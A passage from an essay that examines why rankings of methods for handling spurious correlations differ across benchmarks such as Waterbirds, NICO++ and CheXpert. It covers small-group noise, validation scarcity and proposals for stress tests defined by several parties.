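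Bell and colleagues recommend that a developer with a new dataset calculate its $K$ and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. This gave the best or equal-best result on five of eight datasets. A simpler approach, averaging scores over only the valid benchmarks, chose a better method than averaging over all benchmarks on six of nine datasets. The advice is sensible but not yet well supported, since tossing a coin for each of the nine datasets would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

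### Ranks that depend on a few pictures

Some of the conflict between rankings may be noise. In Bell and colleagues' own runs on NICO++, three methods had worst-group accuracies of 33.33, 35.56 and 37.78 per cent. These equal 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45, which could come from three training runs, each tested on the same group of 15 pictures. If the group is that small, each method differs from the next by one correct answer. The standard error on 45 independent answers is about 7 points, while the published scores of all the methods on NICO++ have a standard deviation of only 5.8. All the methods were tested on the same pictures, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable than these figures suggest.

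Small groups also cause problems before the final test, when developers choose the settings that most methods require. Bell and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on validation data, a separate set held back for this purpose. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* concludes that when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is as strong in the validation set as in training, the validation set has too few examples from the rare groups to reliably predict which model or setting will do best at test. The original papers on these methods often used validation sets with plenty of examples from these groups, which made the methods look more practical than they are.

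Suppose one model correctly classifies 80 per cent of a rare group and another 70 per cent. With five validation pictures from that group, the better model scores higher only about half the time, and the worse one about 23 per cent of the time. With 100 pictures, the better model scores higher about 94 per cent of the time.

### Different expectations or different difficulty

The benchmarks in the table reflect different expectations. Most people would object to a model relying on gender in CheXpert because of fairness, and on the background in Waterbirds because it isn't the bird. One set of X-rays can support several benchmarks, since Bell and colleagues treat race and gender as the spurious attributes in CheXpert, whereas Fel and colleagues treat the chest drain as spurious. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the notions of spuriousness in benchmarks may suit only some contexts.

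These differences don't necessarily explain the conflicting rankings. In Bell and colleagues' comparison, the methods receive group labels that encode the benchmark author's expectation. A method that gives more weight to the group it performs worst on does the same calculation whether the groups are defined by gender or by scenery. Different expectations should change the ranking only if they pick out features that need different treatment, and negation may be one such feature.

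There is more direct evidence for noise and difficulty as explanations. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining was the best method in the published scores, but LISA was the best in Bell and colleagues' own runs with the same dataset and groups. Simple reweighting was the best on Citybirds, which has the same birds, group sizes and $K$ as Waterbirds, and it was only 0.3 points behind LISA on Waterbirds. Expectations can't explain these changes because they hardly differ. Waterbirds and NICO++, the benchmarks whose results conflict most sharply, also have very different values of $K$.

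Researchers could help separate the explanations by keeping the same images and changing the expectation. They could divide the same X-rays by drain in one benchmark and by gender in another, match the group sizes and $K$, and run all 22 methods on both. If the rankings differed by more than they do between repeated runs, the choice of feature would be responsible. Researchers could also test how far difficulty alone can reorder the methods by ranking them on the noisy versions of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made to test $K$, since the expectation stays the same across those versions. For now, noise and difficulty seem the likelier explanation for most of the conflict, with MultiNLI as the best candidate for an exception.

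### Tests from more than one party

Better measurement wouldn't settle who should choose the groups. Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed in 2022 that developers and intended users each define their own stress tests, a proposal that Bell and Wang cite. Each test is a set of examples on which a system must do well enough to pass.

The developer of the robot with the cups might test whether it puts a green cup on the left when told to. A laboratory that uses green cups for contaminated samples might require the robot to put every green cup on the right, even if a technician mistakenly says "left". A robot that always obeys passes the developer's test and fails the laboratory's, and one that always goes by colour does the reverse. A buyer who sees both results, rather than only their average of 50 per cent, can notice the conflict between the two requirements before anyone installs the robot.

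The proposal has drawbacks. Each party needs enough examples for its score to be meaningful, and a small laboratory may have only a handful. People who are affected by a system but don't buy it may have no test unless someone invites them to write one. When two tests conflict, someone must either decide which one the product has to pass or sell two versions.
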